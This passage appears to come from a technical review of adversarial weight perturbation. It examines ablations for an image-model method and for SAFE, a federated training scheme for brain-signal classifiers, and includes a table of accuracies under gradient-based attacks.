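The version that raises the score from 8.2 to 22.2 introduces attacked images as well as AWP, so the rise alone isn't evidence for AWP. TeCoA gets the same robustness score without perturbing the weights. Its accuracy on unaltered images is much lower than GRACE's, but GRACE's loss also includes those images, which could explain part of the difference.

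Two comparisons change only the weight perturbation. Giving sharper layers a higher rank raised the combined score by 5 points. In the full method, raising the maximum rank from 2 to 8 increased ImageNet accuracy under attack from 23.1% to 26.8% but reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. These results show that the form of the weight perturbation matters. Chopra and colleagues don't report results for GRACE with attacked images and no weight perturbation, which would measure AWP's full contribution.

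### Brain signals

A brain-computer interface classifies electrical signals from a person's scalp, for example to tell which movement the person is imagining. *SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) trains such classifiers with federated learning. Each participant's computer trains a copy of the network on that person's recordings and sends only the weights to a central server, which averages them. Each test uses a person whose signals were not in the training data.

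On each participant's computer, SAFE attacks the signals with FGSM and then takes one AWP step with $\gamma = 0.01$. It also replaces standard batch normalization with a version that calculates statistics for each batch, including test batches, because signals differ a lot between people.

Jia and colleagues tested every combination of the three components on two datasets. MI1 has six classes of imagined movement, and ERP1 has two classes of response to a stimulus. These are the average accuracies under attacks that use the network's gradients, with and without AWP:

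| Dataset and normalization | Training signals | Without AWP (%) | With AWP (%) | Gain (points) | Change on unaltered signals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI1, standard | Unaltered | 10.28 | 13.95 | +3.67 | +0.06 |
| MI1, standard | Attacked | 20.27 | 20.21 | −0.06 | −0.48 |
| MI1, per batch | Unaltered | 12.94 | 15.64 | +2.70 | −0.38 |
| MI1, per batch | Attacked | 25.04 | 27.75 | +2.71 | +1.15 |
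| ERP1, standard | Unaltered | 67.04 | 70.43 | +3.39 | +3.01 |
| ERP1, standard | Attacked | 72.62 | 73.53 | +0.91 | +0.74 |
| ERP1, per batch | Unaltered | 70.95 | 71.47 | +0.52 | +0.43 |
| ERP1, per batch | Attacked | 73.78 | 75.11 | +1.33 | +1.18 |

AWP improves robustness in seven of the eight comparisons. On MI1, adding it to training on attacked signals does not improve robustness unless the network also uses the per-batch normalization. Jia and colleagues write that AWP alone significantly reduces accuracy on unaltered signals, but in their results this accuracy rises slightly on MI1 and by 3 points on ERP1.

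As with images, attacking the inputs during training contributes more to robustness than attacking the weights. Training on unaltered signals instead of attacked ones lowers accuracy under attack by 12.1 points on MI1 and 3.6 on ERP1, while removing AWP lowers it by 2.7 and 1.3.
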